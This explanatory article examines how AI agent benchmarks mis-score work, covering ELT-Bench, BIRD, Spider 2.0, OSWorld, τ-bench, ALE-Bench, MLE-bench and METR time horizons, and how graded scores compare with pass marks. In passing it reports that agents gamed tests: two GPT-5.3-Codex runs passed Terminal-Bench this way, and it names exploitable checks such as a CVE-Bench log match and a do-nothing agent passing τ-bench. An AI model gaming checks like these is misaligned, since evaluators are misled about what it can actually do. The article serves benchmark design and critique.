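Each of these allowances can go too far. The factor of 100 has to hold for the whole column, or a table that mixes 12.5 for Avon with 0.3333 for Bath would pass. Row order has to count when the instruction asks for a ranking. Treating an empty cell as zero would accept a table that gives Cork a return rate of 0%, as if it had made sales and none were returned. Accepting a column because nearly all its rows match is also risky. One column in ELT-Bench has the value 1 for 56 posts on a website and 0 for the other 91,910, so a column of all zeros would match on 99.94% of rows.

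If an ambiguous instruction asks for the return rate, two careful agents could report different numbers, one as a share of orders and the other as a share of items. Accounting for format differences can't resolve this. The instruction has to specify which rate to report, or the script has to accept both.

### The ELT-Bench audit

When ELT-Bench came out, an agent running Claude Sonnet 3.5 built 2 of the 203 tables correctly. In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent software with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it built 46 (22.7%). This still seemed low to them, since systems for the related text-to-SQL task exceed 80%, so they examined the 81 tasks in which the agent had produced tables but at least one column didn't match, 660 columns in all.

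For each column, another AI agent looked for a query that would reproduce the stored answer exactly. The difference between that query and the original agent's query showed what had gone wrong. A data engineer then reviewed every diagnosis. Three other people classified a sample of 50 columns, and they agreed closely on whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault (0.85 after correction for chance).

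| Cause of the mismatch | Columns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's mistake | 442 | 67.0% |
| Script rejected an equivalent answer | 156 | 23.6% |
| Ambiguous description | 32 | 4.8% |
| No reasonable query gives the stored answer | 30 | 4.5% |

One of the 156 is a real case like the invented return rates above. A column called "GNP growth rate" held 4.41 for Aruba, and the agent reported 0.0441. All 178 of the agent's values were right apart from the factor of 100, but the script counted none of them as a match.

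Zanoli and colleagues emphasize that 67 of the 81 failed tasks (82.7%) contained at least one fault in the benchmark. The agent had also made mistakes in 55 of those 67, so only 12 tasks failed purely because of the benchmark, and the 82.7% figure overstates the share of wrong verdicts.

The effect on the score is smaller but still large. Zanoli and colleagues wrote a type-aware script and removed the 30 columns with unreachable answers, then scored the agent again:

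| Scoring | Tables passed (of 203) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46 | 22.7% |
| Type-aware script only | 61 | 30.0% |
| Faulty columns removed only | 50 | 24.6% |
| Both | 66 | 32.5% |

A second agent, which used the same model but different software, rose from 20.2% to 32.5%, so the 2.5-point gap between the two agents disappeared.

Much of the remaining failure occurs because a table passes only if every column matches. Even under the original script, about 71% of the columns that the audit could compare were correct, but fewer than a quarter of the tables passed.

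To test whether the new script had become too lenient, three engineers judged 50 columns without knowing either script's verdict. The sample included 20 columns that only the new script accepted, and the engineers' majority accepted all 20. That is reassuring, although 20 out of 20 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%. They also judged 7 of 15 columns equivalent that both scripts had rejected. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the corrected score may still be too low. (The paper counts the other eight as disagreements too, which can't be right for a yes-or-no judgment.)

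The 30 unreachable answers could not be repaired. One task was to flag posts by "the most influential user", but the stored answer flagged two users who ranked 306th and 307th by reputation. Three engineers each wrote new queries for all 30 columns from the task descriptions, and on average any two agreed on only 58%. Replacing the old answers would have meant choosing one person's interpretation, so Zanoli and colleagues deleted the columns.

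They did not change the 32 ambiguous columns, arguing that agents should be able to handle unclear requests. One of these columns is for the number of matches a football team won "in the 2010 season". The agent chose 2009/10, but the stored answer was for 2010/11. A person given this request at work would ask which season was meant. An agent that can't ask has to guess, so a wrong answer is little evidence of how well it works with data.

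### Wrong queries in BIRD and Spider 2.0

Text-to-SQL shows the same problems more clearly, because the script compares each answer with the result of only one stored query. Jin, Zhu and two co-authors examined 498 questions from a subset of BIRD and the 121 questions with public stored queries from one version of Spider 2.0. Jin also worked on ELT-Bench and its audit. An AI agent tested each stored query against the database and flagged possible faults. Two of the four authors checked each flag independently, and all four settled disagreements. They then looked for the same mistakes in related questions.

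They found faults in 52.8% of the BIRD questions and 62.8% of the Spider 2.0 questions. An earlier review by experts at Arcwise had found faults in 32.3% of the same BIRD questions. One BIRD question asks about enrollment in grades 1 to 12, but the stored query uses figures that include kindergarten. A Spider 2.0 query swaps latitude and longitude. In seven other Spider 2.0 questions, an answer passes only if the agent removes the quotation marks from the text, a requirement that isn't in the question.

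Many faults don't change a given agent's verdict, because the definition of a fault is broad and includes ambiguous questions. To measure the effect on scores, Jin and Zhu drew 100 BIRD questions at random, corrected 48 of them, and ran 16 agents on both versions. On average, 16.4 of an agent's fails became passes and 8.0 of its passes became fails. Twelve agents scored higher after the correction and four scored lower.

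After the correction, CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. The largest moves were nine places up and nine places down. The rankings before and after the correction had a correlation of only 0.32, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Some of these moves reflect small changes in score, because agents tested on 100 questions can be only a point or two apart, but CHESS's 19-point gain was large.

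Not all of that rise came from fairer scoring. For 12 of the 26 questions that CHESS newly passed, Jin and Zhu had corrected the query and left the question unchanged. For the other 14, they had also rewritten the question or the background information, so CHESS had clearer instructions.

In five of the 12 stored queries, the annotators had forgotten to tell the database to count each item only once. CHESS did this correctly and failed. Another agent, SFT CodeS-15B, made the annotators' mistake on two of the questions and passed. The fly study's gait stage had the same weakness, since a program could pass by repeating the errors of the scientist's algorithm.

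A wrong query can also pass when the stored query is right, if both happen to return the same answer on the data. One question asks which driver had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, so a lap of 11 minutes sorts before one of 2 minutes. This didn't affect the answer for the recorded laps, and a query that sorted the times as text still found the right driver. Jin and Zhu added an invented driver with an 11-minute lap, and made similar additions for five other questions.

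### False fails on the desktop

A desktop task usually has more acceptable end states than a database query. Xie and colleagues had spent over 400 hours on checks for OSWorld, but other research groups and companies reported about 300 problems after its release. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that a team of about ten people took roughly two months to fix the problems.

Many of the problems arose because the script rejected a sound solution. In one task, the agent had to join two data files, but the instruction didn't specify what to do with the second file's header row. In another, it had to double-space two paragraphs, but the instruction didn't specify whether to include the empty line between them. Agents also failed for using a different but equivalent spreadsheet formula. Some tasks counted as impossible until an agent found a way to do them. XLANG Lab mostly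 left the instructions as they were and changed the scripts, often by adding acceptable answers. Accepting several answers handles ambiguity better than accepting only one, as long as someone has thought of all the reasonable readings.

Some problems remained after the repairs. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 failed runs from five benchmarks, including 57 from the repaired OSWorld. Two AI models from different companies judged every run from its screenshots and actions. Two groups of people separately judged 104 of the runs, including all those the models disagreed on.

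Ten of the 57 OSWorld verdicts (17.5%) were wrong. Eight of them marked valid alternative solutions as fails. The other two came from broken tasks, such as one that asked for the battery level on a virtual machine without a battery. Across all five benchmarks, 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. The error rate ranged from none of 24 on WorkArena, which checks records in business software, to 5 of 23 on two web benchmarks.

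With only 57 runs, the true rate on OSWorld could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 29%. On the 104 runs that all four judges reviewed, the share of verdicts each considered wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. Without the screenshots, one model found 8 false fails instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

As agents improve, correct work that the script rejects makes up a larger share of their failures. If the script rejects correct work on 5% of the tasks, those tasks account for one eighth of the failures of an agent that scores 60% and half the failures of one that scores 90%.

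Websites cause further false fails because they change after the stored answer is written. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that such changes had broken 13 of the 46 OSWorld tasks in the Chrome browser, which lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 points. OSWorld-Verified, released later in 2025, addressed many of these cases, but the research group Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the tasks in a later version still depend on live data from the internet.

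### Passing by doing nothing

Dong and colleagues started from failures, as did the ELT-Bench auditors and the evaluators in the fly study, so they all had little chance of finding false passes. Zhu and colleagues looked for errors in both directions. They wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which sets out requirements for sound tasks, scoring and reporting. When they applied it to ten widely used benchmarks, they found that seven had flawed outcome checks.

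τ-bench tests customer service agents. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, and a script checks that the booking database hasn't changed. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes all of these tasks. Its score of 38% was higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

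The checklist has three rules for comparing end states. The stored answer must cover every state that a successful agent could reach. The script must also check things that should have stayed the same, such as other customers' bookings. The required change must be too complex for an agent to make by accident or with a trivial action. The airline tasks break the third rule because they require no change. A check that the agent also told the customer why the request was impossible would have fixed this.

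OSWorld handles the 30 impossible tasks among its 369 better, since an agent passes them only by declaring the task impossible, not by doing nothing. However, an agent that immediately declared every task impossible would pass all 30 and score 8.1%. Of the 26 combinations of model and input format that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024, 21 scored lower than that. A benchmark's report should include the scores of such trivial agents as a baseline for judging low scores.

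A script can also accept bad results on ordinary tasks. In one OSWorld task, the user asks the agent to zoom out a little because a spreadsheet's cells are too big. The sheet is at 260%, and the script only checks that the zoom level has gone down. Epoch AI notes that an agent could pass by zooming out to 10%, which would make the sheet useless. In a hacking benchmark called CVE-Bench, one attack makes a database pause. The script looked for the pause command in the database's log, so an agent could pass by including the command in a query without running it. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw had inflated the success rate by 32.5 points.

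### Agents and students on OSWorld

OSWorld is one of the few benchmarks of this kind with a human baseline. The participants were computer science majors with basic computer skills who hadn't seen the tasks or used the software before. They completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of just under two minutes. Their success rate was between 70% and 75% in every category of software.

The best agent that Xie and colleagues tested for the original paper scored 12.24%. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results. Intelligence-Indeed Agent had the highest score, 90.2%.

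Agents are therefore well above the students' score, but the comparison isn't fair. The students worked on the original tasks, with all the faults that XLANG Lab later fixed, while the agents worked on the repaired ones. Some of the students' failures would presumably have become passes under the new scripts. XLANG Lab still used the old human figure when it launched OSWorld-Verified, dividing an agent's new score of 60.76% by it to report 84.4% of human capability. The students were also beginners with this software. Someone who edits images every day would probably do better on the image-editing tasks, so the baseline is closer to a capable newcomer's performance than to an expert's.

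Epoch AI's review of OSWorld concluded that about 10% of the tasks had serious errors, after one reviewer inspected every task and another checked a sample. They also found many instructions ambiguous. One task asks the agent to align "the first textbox" on a slide, which could mean moving the text within the box or moving the box itself, and on two of the slides the box is part of a group. The reviewers couldn't agree on whether the instruction was clear enough. If about a tenth of the tasks are faulty, an agent that scores 90% may have little left to gain except by guessing which results the script accepts. OSWorld would then be close to saturation, the state in which a benchmark no longer separates the best agents.

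High scores don't necessarily mean that agents are good at using a mouse and menus either. Because the script checks only the end state, an agent can edit a spreadsheet with a few lines of code, without using the spreadsheet program. Epoch AI estimates that about 15% of the tasks need only typed commands, and that in another 30% code can replace much of the clicking. The method makes no difference to a user who just wants the spreadsheet edited.

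XLANG Lab's successor benchmark, OSWorld 2.0, has much longer tasks. Epoch AI puts the median time for a skilled person at about 1.6 hours, compared with the students' two minutes. The 108 tasks have many weighted checkpoints, and agents are scored on both the average share of checkpoints they satisfy and the share of tasks in which they satisfy all of them. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) listed GPT-5.5 at 46.7% on the first, more lenient measure in September 2026, though the official results hadn't been updated since June. An agent could get that score without completing any task.

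## Programming contests scored again at different pass marks

When the best agents' scores bunch together, benchmark makers usually write harder tasks, as XLANG Lab did with OSWorld 2.0. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) argue that much of this bunching comes from the scoring rather than from easy tasks. Dong also led the review of failed desktop runs in the previous section. The three used different rules to rescore runs that other teams had released. Their main evidence comes from programming contests, where many people have attempted the same tasks as the agents.

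### Human rankings as pass marks

The Japanese company AtCoder runs programming contests on problems for which nobody can compute the best answer. In one, entrants write a program that picks 50 of 1,000 food orders and plans a courier's route, visiting each restaurant before its customer. Shorter routes earn more points. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) turned 40 of these contests into a benchmark. Some lasted about four hours and others one or two weeks, and a contest typically draws around 1,000 people.

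ALE-Bench runs the agent's program on the hidden inputs that decided the original contest, and the program's total score gives it a place in the human ranking. Any place in that ranking can serve as a pass mark. In a contest with 1,000 entrants, an agent needs about as many points as the person in 500th place to pass at the human median. ALE-Bench itself converts each rank into a "performance" number and averages these over the 40 contests, without using a pass mark. Performance usually lies between 0 and 3,500 and averages 1,260 for people.

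*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. Many of the datasets are images, such as photographs of diseased leaves. An agent passes if its predictions would have won at least a bronze medal. In competitions with 1,000 or more teams, bronze goes to the top 10% and gold to roughly the top 1%. With fewer than 100 teams, bronze goes to the top 40% and gold to the top 10%.

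The best agent of 2024 won a medal in 16.9% of the competitions. The agent in *ScienceFlow* (2026) won a medal in 54 of the 75 (72%), although this counts a competition if any archived run won a medal.

A public ranking is a cheap human baseline with far more participants than an evaluator could hire. However, anyone can enter these contests, so the median entrant isn't necessarily an expert. Models and people also work under different conditions. Imajuku and colleagues gave models four hours even for contests that had given people two weeks, but one model wrote more than 100 programs in that time. Chan and colleagues had to make new test sets for many competitions because Kaggle hadn't released the originals. Agents can also use methods that people invented after the competition ended.

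### The median human and the contest winner

Dong and colleagues had results for 145 models on ALE-Bench and used a statistical test to sort the top ten into groups. Each model down the ranking starts a new group if it is significantly worse than the top model in the current group. Ranked by contest performance, the official measure, the top ten form three groups.

Dong and colleagues then scored the same runs as if ALE-Bench had a pass mark at the median human. The top ten now form one group, and five models pass 39 of the 40 contests. Overall, 47.8% of runs beat the median human, but a run that would have won the contest gets the same result as one that finishes just above the median.

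A similar case outside this experiment is Stanford AIMS Lab's database entry *ALE-Bench*, which reduces every result to accepted or not accepted. In ALE-Bench's software, "accepted" means only that the program ran within its limits and gave a validly formatted answer, however poor. The first four models listed in the entry score between 0.995 and 1.

The usual remedy would be a higher pass mark. To test it, Dong and colleagues split the 141 models whose release dates they knew or could estimate into 46 from 2025 or earlier and 95 from after that. They then applied several pass marks and several graded scores to both sets:

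| Scoring | Groups in the earlier top ten | Groups in the later top ten | Earlier models with zero in every contest | Later models with zero in every contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark: median human | 1 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Pass mark: contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% | 73% |
| Pass mark tuned to separate the earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Pass mark that half the earlier models reach, set per contest | 1 | 1 | 4% | 0% |
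| Six pass marks per contest | 2 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Partial credit up to the median human, none beyond | 2 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Graded, with credit beyond the median human | 2 | 3 | 0% | 0% |

When the pass mark is set at the contest winner's result, the top ten later models do split into two groups. But 89% of the earlier models and 73% of the later ones fail all 40 contests, so most models get identical scores. The mark is attainable, since Sakana AI, which built ALE-Bench with AtCoder, reports that its agent won a live AtCoder contest against 804 people.

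Partial credit for runs that fall short of the median human doesn't separate the later models. Almost all the useful differences among them are above the median, where better performance earns no extra credit under either pass/fail or partial-credit scoring.

The number of groups is somewhat uncertain because there are only 40 contests. When Dong and colleagues repeatedly redrew the set of contests at random, the median-human mark produced one group every time, while the graded score produced at least two 99.6% of the time. The evidence for two groups under the graded score is therefore strong, and the evidence for a third is weaker. The release dates of 63 of the later models are reconstructions, but the other 32 models still form three groups under the graded score and one under the median-human mark.

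### Why a pass mark shows one band of ability

Imagine three models whose typical performances are 1,200, 1,800 and 2,400. Each model's results vary from contest to contest, with a standard deviation of 300. If the results follow a normal distribution, the models can expect to pass this many of 40 contests:

| Pass mark | Model at 1,200 | Model at 1,800 | Model at 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 20 | 39 | 40 |
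| 2,100 | 0 | 6 | 34 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The lowest mark separates the weakest model from the other two but barely distinguishes those two. The middle mark clearly separates the two stronger models, and the highest mark hardly separates any of the three. A pass mark is informative only about models that sometimes pass and sometimes fail, so raising it changes the range of ability it can measure but doesn't widen that range. Using several marks per contest covers several ranges, and a graded score works like a pass mark at every possible value.

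Kaggle medals show what happens to agents below the informative range. *MLE-World* (2026) reports 306 submissions to 17 of the MLE-bench competitions by six versions of an agent. No submission won gold in 12 of the competitions, and none won any medal in nine. More than half of the golds came from one competition with only 50 teams, where the top five won gold. In another, the task was to find cacti in aerial photographs, and 150 teams had a perfect score of 1. A submission that scored 0.99996 therefore won no medal, although it beat almost 88% of the human entries.

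The pass mark also affected which version looked better. One version won gold in 6 of its 51 runs and beat 37% of human entries on average, while another won gold in only 3 runs but beat 47%. *MLE-World* therefore uses that percentile as its main measure. *AIRA_2* (2026) does the same because small changes near a medal boundary add noise to the medal rate. A weakness of percentiles is that a small change in score can shift them a lot when human scores are close together. In a competition on English text, raising accuracy from 0.964 to 0.990 moves a submission from the 6th to the 47th percentile.

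The effect also appears with pass marks that aren't based on human performance. In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 16 agents to speed up 32 scientific programs without changing what they compute. The agents had similar correctness scores, getting between 26 and 32 programs right. If a pass requires a program to be correct and at least 1.25 times as fast as before, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Astra tie with 24 passes each. If a pass requires a correct program that is at least twice as fast, GPT-6 Astra has 17 passes and GPT-6.1 Terra has 8, the fewest of the 16 agents.

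### A score that continues past the reference

The graded score in the last row of the ALE-Bench table places each result on a scale where the baseline earns 0 and the reference earns 1. For ALE-Bench, Dong and colleagues use a contestant at the bottom quartile as the baseline and the median contestant as the reference.

To illustrate the formula, suppose a program takes 80 seconds (the baseline) and an expert has cut this to 20 seconds (the reference). The score for any other running time follows from three requirements.

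First, the score should be the same whether the evaluator measures time in seconds or minutes. It can therefore depend only on a ratio, here x, the baseline's running time divided by the program's.

Second, credit should add up. If one change makes the program x times as fast and another then makes it y times as fast again, the total credit should be the sum of the credit for each change:

f(xy) = f(x) + f(y).

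A program that is 8 times as fast has doubled its speed three times, so it must earn three times the credit for one doubling. The score is logarithmic because the only continuous functions that satisfy this equation are f(x) = k · log x, where k is a constant.

Third, the reference has to earn exactly 1, which fixes k. If J is the agent's result, the score is

log(J / J_baseline) / log(J_reference / J_baseline).

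If the agent cuts the program's running time to 10 seconds, the program runs 8 times as fast as the baseline, while the expert's version runs 4 times as fast. The agent's score is log 8 / log 4 = 1.5. Dong and colleagues also give a score of 0 to any run that fails the correctness check or does worse than the baseline, and they cap the score for each task at 3.

The table compares this score with a pass mark at the expert's time and with two linear scores, which are also 0 at the baseline and 1 at the reference:

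| Agent's program | Pass/fail | Linear in seconds saved | Linear in speed | Clipped log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | Fail | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 20 seconds | Pass | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 seconds | Pass | 1.17 | 2.33 | 1.5 |
| 5 seconds | Pass | 1.25 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.5 seconds | Pass | 1.33 | 53 | 3 (3.66 without the clip) |

The linear score depends heavily on whether the evaluator records time or speed, while the logarithmic score is the same either way. A few tasks can also determine most of the result under linear scoring. On ALE-Bench, the top 5% of tasks (two contests out of 40) contribute 79% of the total linear score but 11% of the total logarithmic score.

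The clip limits the effect of tasks on which the reference barely beats the baseline. If an expert made a program only 1.001 times as fast, an agent that made it twice as fast would earn log 2 / log 1.001, or about 693 points, without the clip. On a benchmark of 498 tasks, one real task of this kind would have accounted for a third of the total score. The clip caps each task's score at 3, so a single task can add at most 3 divided by the number of tasks to the average.

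Dong and colleagues call the clip value of 3 a convention, and it affects only 4% of ALE-Bench runs. They write that removing the clip doesn't change the number of groups, but in their results the earlier top ten form two groups with the clip and one without it.

The second requirement is also a choice. It gives equal credit for cutting a program's running time from 1 second to half a second and from 80 seconds to 40, though someone waiting for the result may value the second change far more. Liu and colleagues instead score the share of running time saved, so a program that is twice as fast scores 50% and one that is four times as fast scores 75%. This reflects the time a user gains, but very fast programs get similar scores. A program that is 10 times as fast scores 90%, and one that is 100 times as fast scores 99%.

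### Closing the gap to a specialist model

Many quantities, including most Kaggle metrics, have no natural zero, so their ratios mean little. For these, Dong and colleagues propose a linear score with the same limits. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses an unclipped linear score on MLE-bench, with 0 for a do-nothing submission and 100 for the gold medal threshold.

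Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, apply the same idea to scientific tasks in which an agent has to find and operate a published specialist model. Their score is the share of the gap closed:

(S − B) / (R − B),

where S is the agent's score, B is the score of the language model answering alone, and R is the score of the specialist model.

One task is to estimate from images how far the light of galaxies has shifted toward red, a measure of their distance. The accuracy measure, R², is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for guessing the average every time. The language model alone scores −2.701 and the specialist model 0.753. The agents' completed runs average −0.109, slightly worse than always guessing the average. They still close (−0.109 + 2.701) / (0.753 + 2.701), or 75%, of the gap between the two models, mostly because the language model's score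 is so low.

Wiedmann and colleagues also report a pass/fail hurdle, which requires an R² above 0.25 on this task. Of the completed runs, 53.8% fail it. A graded score can thus mislead if its baseline is too low, and reporting a pass mark beside it reveals the problem. The graded score is also undefined when the specialist is no better than the language model, as on Wiedmann and colleagues' astronomy questions.

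### Passing runs that differ more than tenfold

Some tests measure a quantity but report only a pass or a fail. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes Terminal-Bench 2.0 as the standard benchmark for agents that work at a command line. In one of its 89 tasks, the agent must speed up a slow database query. The test times the agent's query but reports only whether the time is below a threshold.

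Dong and colleagues found 18 tasks that work this way. They ran 13 of them again, changing the tests only to print the quantity. Four models attempted each task three times, for 156 runs. On passes and fails alone, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro were statistically tied with each other but not with GPT-5.3-Codex.

The three tied models had very different results on the quantities the tests measured. All their runs passed a task about speeding up a portfolio calculation, but Claude Opus 5's median speedup was 10.9-fold, while the other two models' was 1.3-fold, about the same as the reference solution's. On a task about reconstructing a neural network, the models' median errors differed by a factor of more than 30, from 0.016 to 0.60. Across all four models, 69% of the passing runs beat the reference solution.

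These differences on single tasks don't produce a clear ranking. The printed quantities separated four of the six pairs of models, and the pass/fail verdicts separated three. The additional pair was Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the difference between them disappeared when Dong and colleagues counted only passing runs. Three attempts per task are too few to settle whether these two models differ.

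The printed values also made two runs by GPT-5.3-Codex stand out, both of which had passed by gaming the test. Evaluators have reason to inspect a passing run when its value is implausibly good.

### Where grading made no difference

Dong and colleagues rescored four other benchmarks. For MLE-bench, the reference was the gold medal threshold. In AlgoTune, models must speed up numerical programs. In *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), the 498-task benchmark mentioned above, agents speed up widely used Python libraries, and the reference is an expert's patch. The next section covers the fourth benchmark, a set of tasks from METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks that agents can complete.

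This table gives the number of distinguishable groups among the top ten models, or among all seven for SWE-fficiency:

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Official score | Pass/fail | Credit up to the reference | Credit beyond the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | Pass/fail | 4 | 3 | 3 |
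| METR | 3.7% | Pass/fail | 3 | 3 | Not available |

Credit beyond the reference helps separate the models on ALE-Bench and, slightly, on AlgoTune. On MLE-bench, medals already separate the top models well, and graded scores make the ranking less clear because a few extreme Kaggle scores add noise. In METR's data, few runs beat the reference, and the released scores are capped at it, so Dong and colleagues couldn't give credit beyond it. These results fit the explanation above, since a pass mark in the middle of the models' range already provides most of the separation between them.

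The result for SWE-fficiency is more surprising, because its official score separates the models worst even though it is graded. Ma and colleagues had rejected a "percent solved" score because they expected it to stay near 0% at first and near 100% later. They instead divide the agent's speedup by the expert's, so an agent that achieves a 1.2× speedup where the expert achieved 5× gets 0.24. They then combine the task scores with a harmonic mean, which gives low scores great weight.

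A failed patch counts as no speedup at all. Suppose an agent matches the expert on nine tasks and fails a tenth, on which the expert's patch was 100 times as fast as the original. The ratios are nine ones and 0.01. Their ordinary average is 0.90, but their harmonic mean is 10 / (9 + 100), or 0.09. A few failures can therefore hide everything the agent did well. (The comparison isn't exact, because the official score covers all 498 tasks and the others only the 430 on which the expert's speedup was at least 1.2.)

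A score can separate agents into more groups without measuring the right thing. Six of the tied top agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differ by a factor of 7.3 in how much text they process per run, and sorting them by that amount would separate them clearly but wouldn't rank them by quality. Dong and colleagues so keep resource use separate from the graded score. Among the later models, the ranking by their graded score has a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by AtCoder's contest rating, compared with 0.91 for the median-human pass mark and 0.61 for the contest-winner mark.

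This check is weaker than it looks because the rating is calculated from contest ranks, so it uses the same kind of evidence as the score. Imajuku and colleagues also advise against using the rating for AI models, since one exceptional result can inflate it. In their tests, one model ranked in the top 12% of people by rating but only in the top 22% by average performance.

Many tasks have no quantity to grade. Besides the 18 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0, Dong and colleagues checked 30 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, 30 from the software repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 20 from a successor to τ-bench, and found no such quantity in any of them. With samples this small, the true share of tasks that have one could still be 10 to 15%. A browser setting, for example, is either on or off, so no result can be better than correct. On SWE-bench Verified, errors in the tests are also larger than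 the gaps between neighboring agents, and giving credit for results better than the reference can't fix that. The formula can't be applied to reports and other documents graded against a rubric, because they have neither a fixed correctness check nor a single quantity to maximize.

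## METR's task suite and pass marks set by human performance

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, converts an agent's passes and fails into a time horizon, usually for a 50% chance of success. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should pass about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit METR's chart of time horizons against release dates with helping to inspire calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. For the tasks behind the chart, METR uses people's scores to set some of the pass marks and measures the length of nearly every task by the time people need to do it.

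### Three collections of tasks

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks from three collections:

| Collection | Tasks | Human time | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | The right answer |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | The right answer, or the target score that human participants had to reach |
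| RE-Bench | 7 | Set at 8 hours | The average score of people who worked for 7 to 9 hours |

SWAA tasks are single steps, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. HCAST covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Software scores each HCAST task from 0 to 1, and many tasks allow only 0 or 1. For the rest, METR's staff chose a pass mark by hand. In one eight-hour task, the aim is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies by a factor of 30.

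RE-Bench tasks are small machine learning research projects with no natural finishing point. In one, the agent has to get an older model, GPT-3.5, to solve as many programming problems as possible. METR gave people eight hours and asked them to score as high as they could.

These pass marks differ in strictness. METR bases the length of an HCAST task only on the times of people who reached the target. The pass mark on a RE-Bench task is the average of people's scores, and many of those people fall short of it. Suppose five people get GPT-3.5 to solve 4%, 8%, 9%, 11% and 28% of the problems. The average is 12%, so four of the five would fail. The RE-Bench participants could also use AI tools, which may have raised the pass marks above what people could reach unaided.

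METR now runs an agent six times on each task. Its staff and AI models then look for reward hacking, where the agent satisfied the scoring software without doing the task properly, and human reviewers decide whether to change the verdict. They also check whether the agent was allowed to process enough text to finish, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. This review also catches false passes, whereas the evaluators in the earlier cases mostly investigated failures.

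### From verdicts to hours

Kwa and colleagues assume that an agent's chance of passing falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply the success rate falls. When t equals h, p is 50%. For each agent, a program finds the values of h and β that best fit its passes and fails. Each task in a large group of similar tasks gets less weight.

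Any other horizon follows from h and β. For 80%, (t/h)^β must equal 1/4, which gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Take two agents that both have a 50% horizon of two hours, one with β = 1 and the other with β = 2:

| Task length | Success rate with β = 1 | Success rate with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 6% |

The first agent's 80% horizon is 30 minutes and the second's is an hour. Someone who needs reliable work would prefer the second agent, though the two have the same 50% horizon.

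Among the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but both grew at nearly the same rate. The 50% horizon doubled every 207 days from 2019 to 2025 and the 80% horizon every 204 days.

An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours can be much more likely to pass some two-hour tasks than others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

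The shape of the curve can also make a model's 50% horizon fall when its results improve. In a research note on the method, METR (2026) took Claude Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a pass. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there force a flatter curve, which then predicts more success on very long tasks. Without those failures, the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

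### How METR timed people

For HCAST and RE-Bench, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They had about five years of experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On HCAST they worked in the same computing environment as the agents, without AI tools, while METR recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other participants. METR employees did each SWAA task three or four times, in a web app that could time answers that took only a second or two.

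Kwa and colleagues had more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at SWAA tasks, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer ones. For HCAST and SWAA, the length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, the square root of 1 × 4.)

Dropping failed human attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. If two people finish in three and five hours and two others give up after eight, the geometric mean of the successful times is 3.9 hours. Counting each failure as eight hours raises it to 5.6 hours, and even that is probably too low, since the people who gave up would have needed longer.

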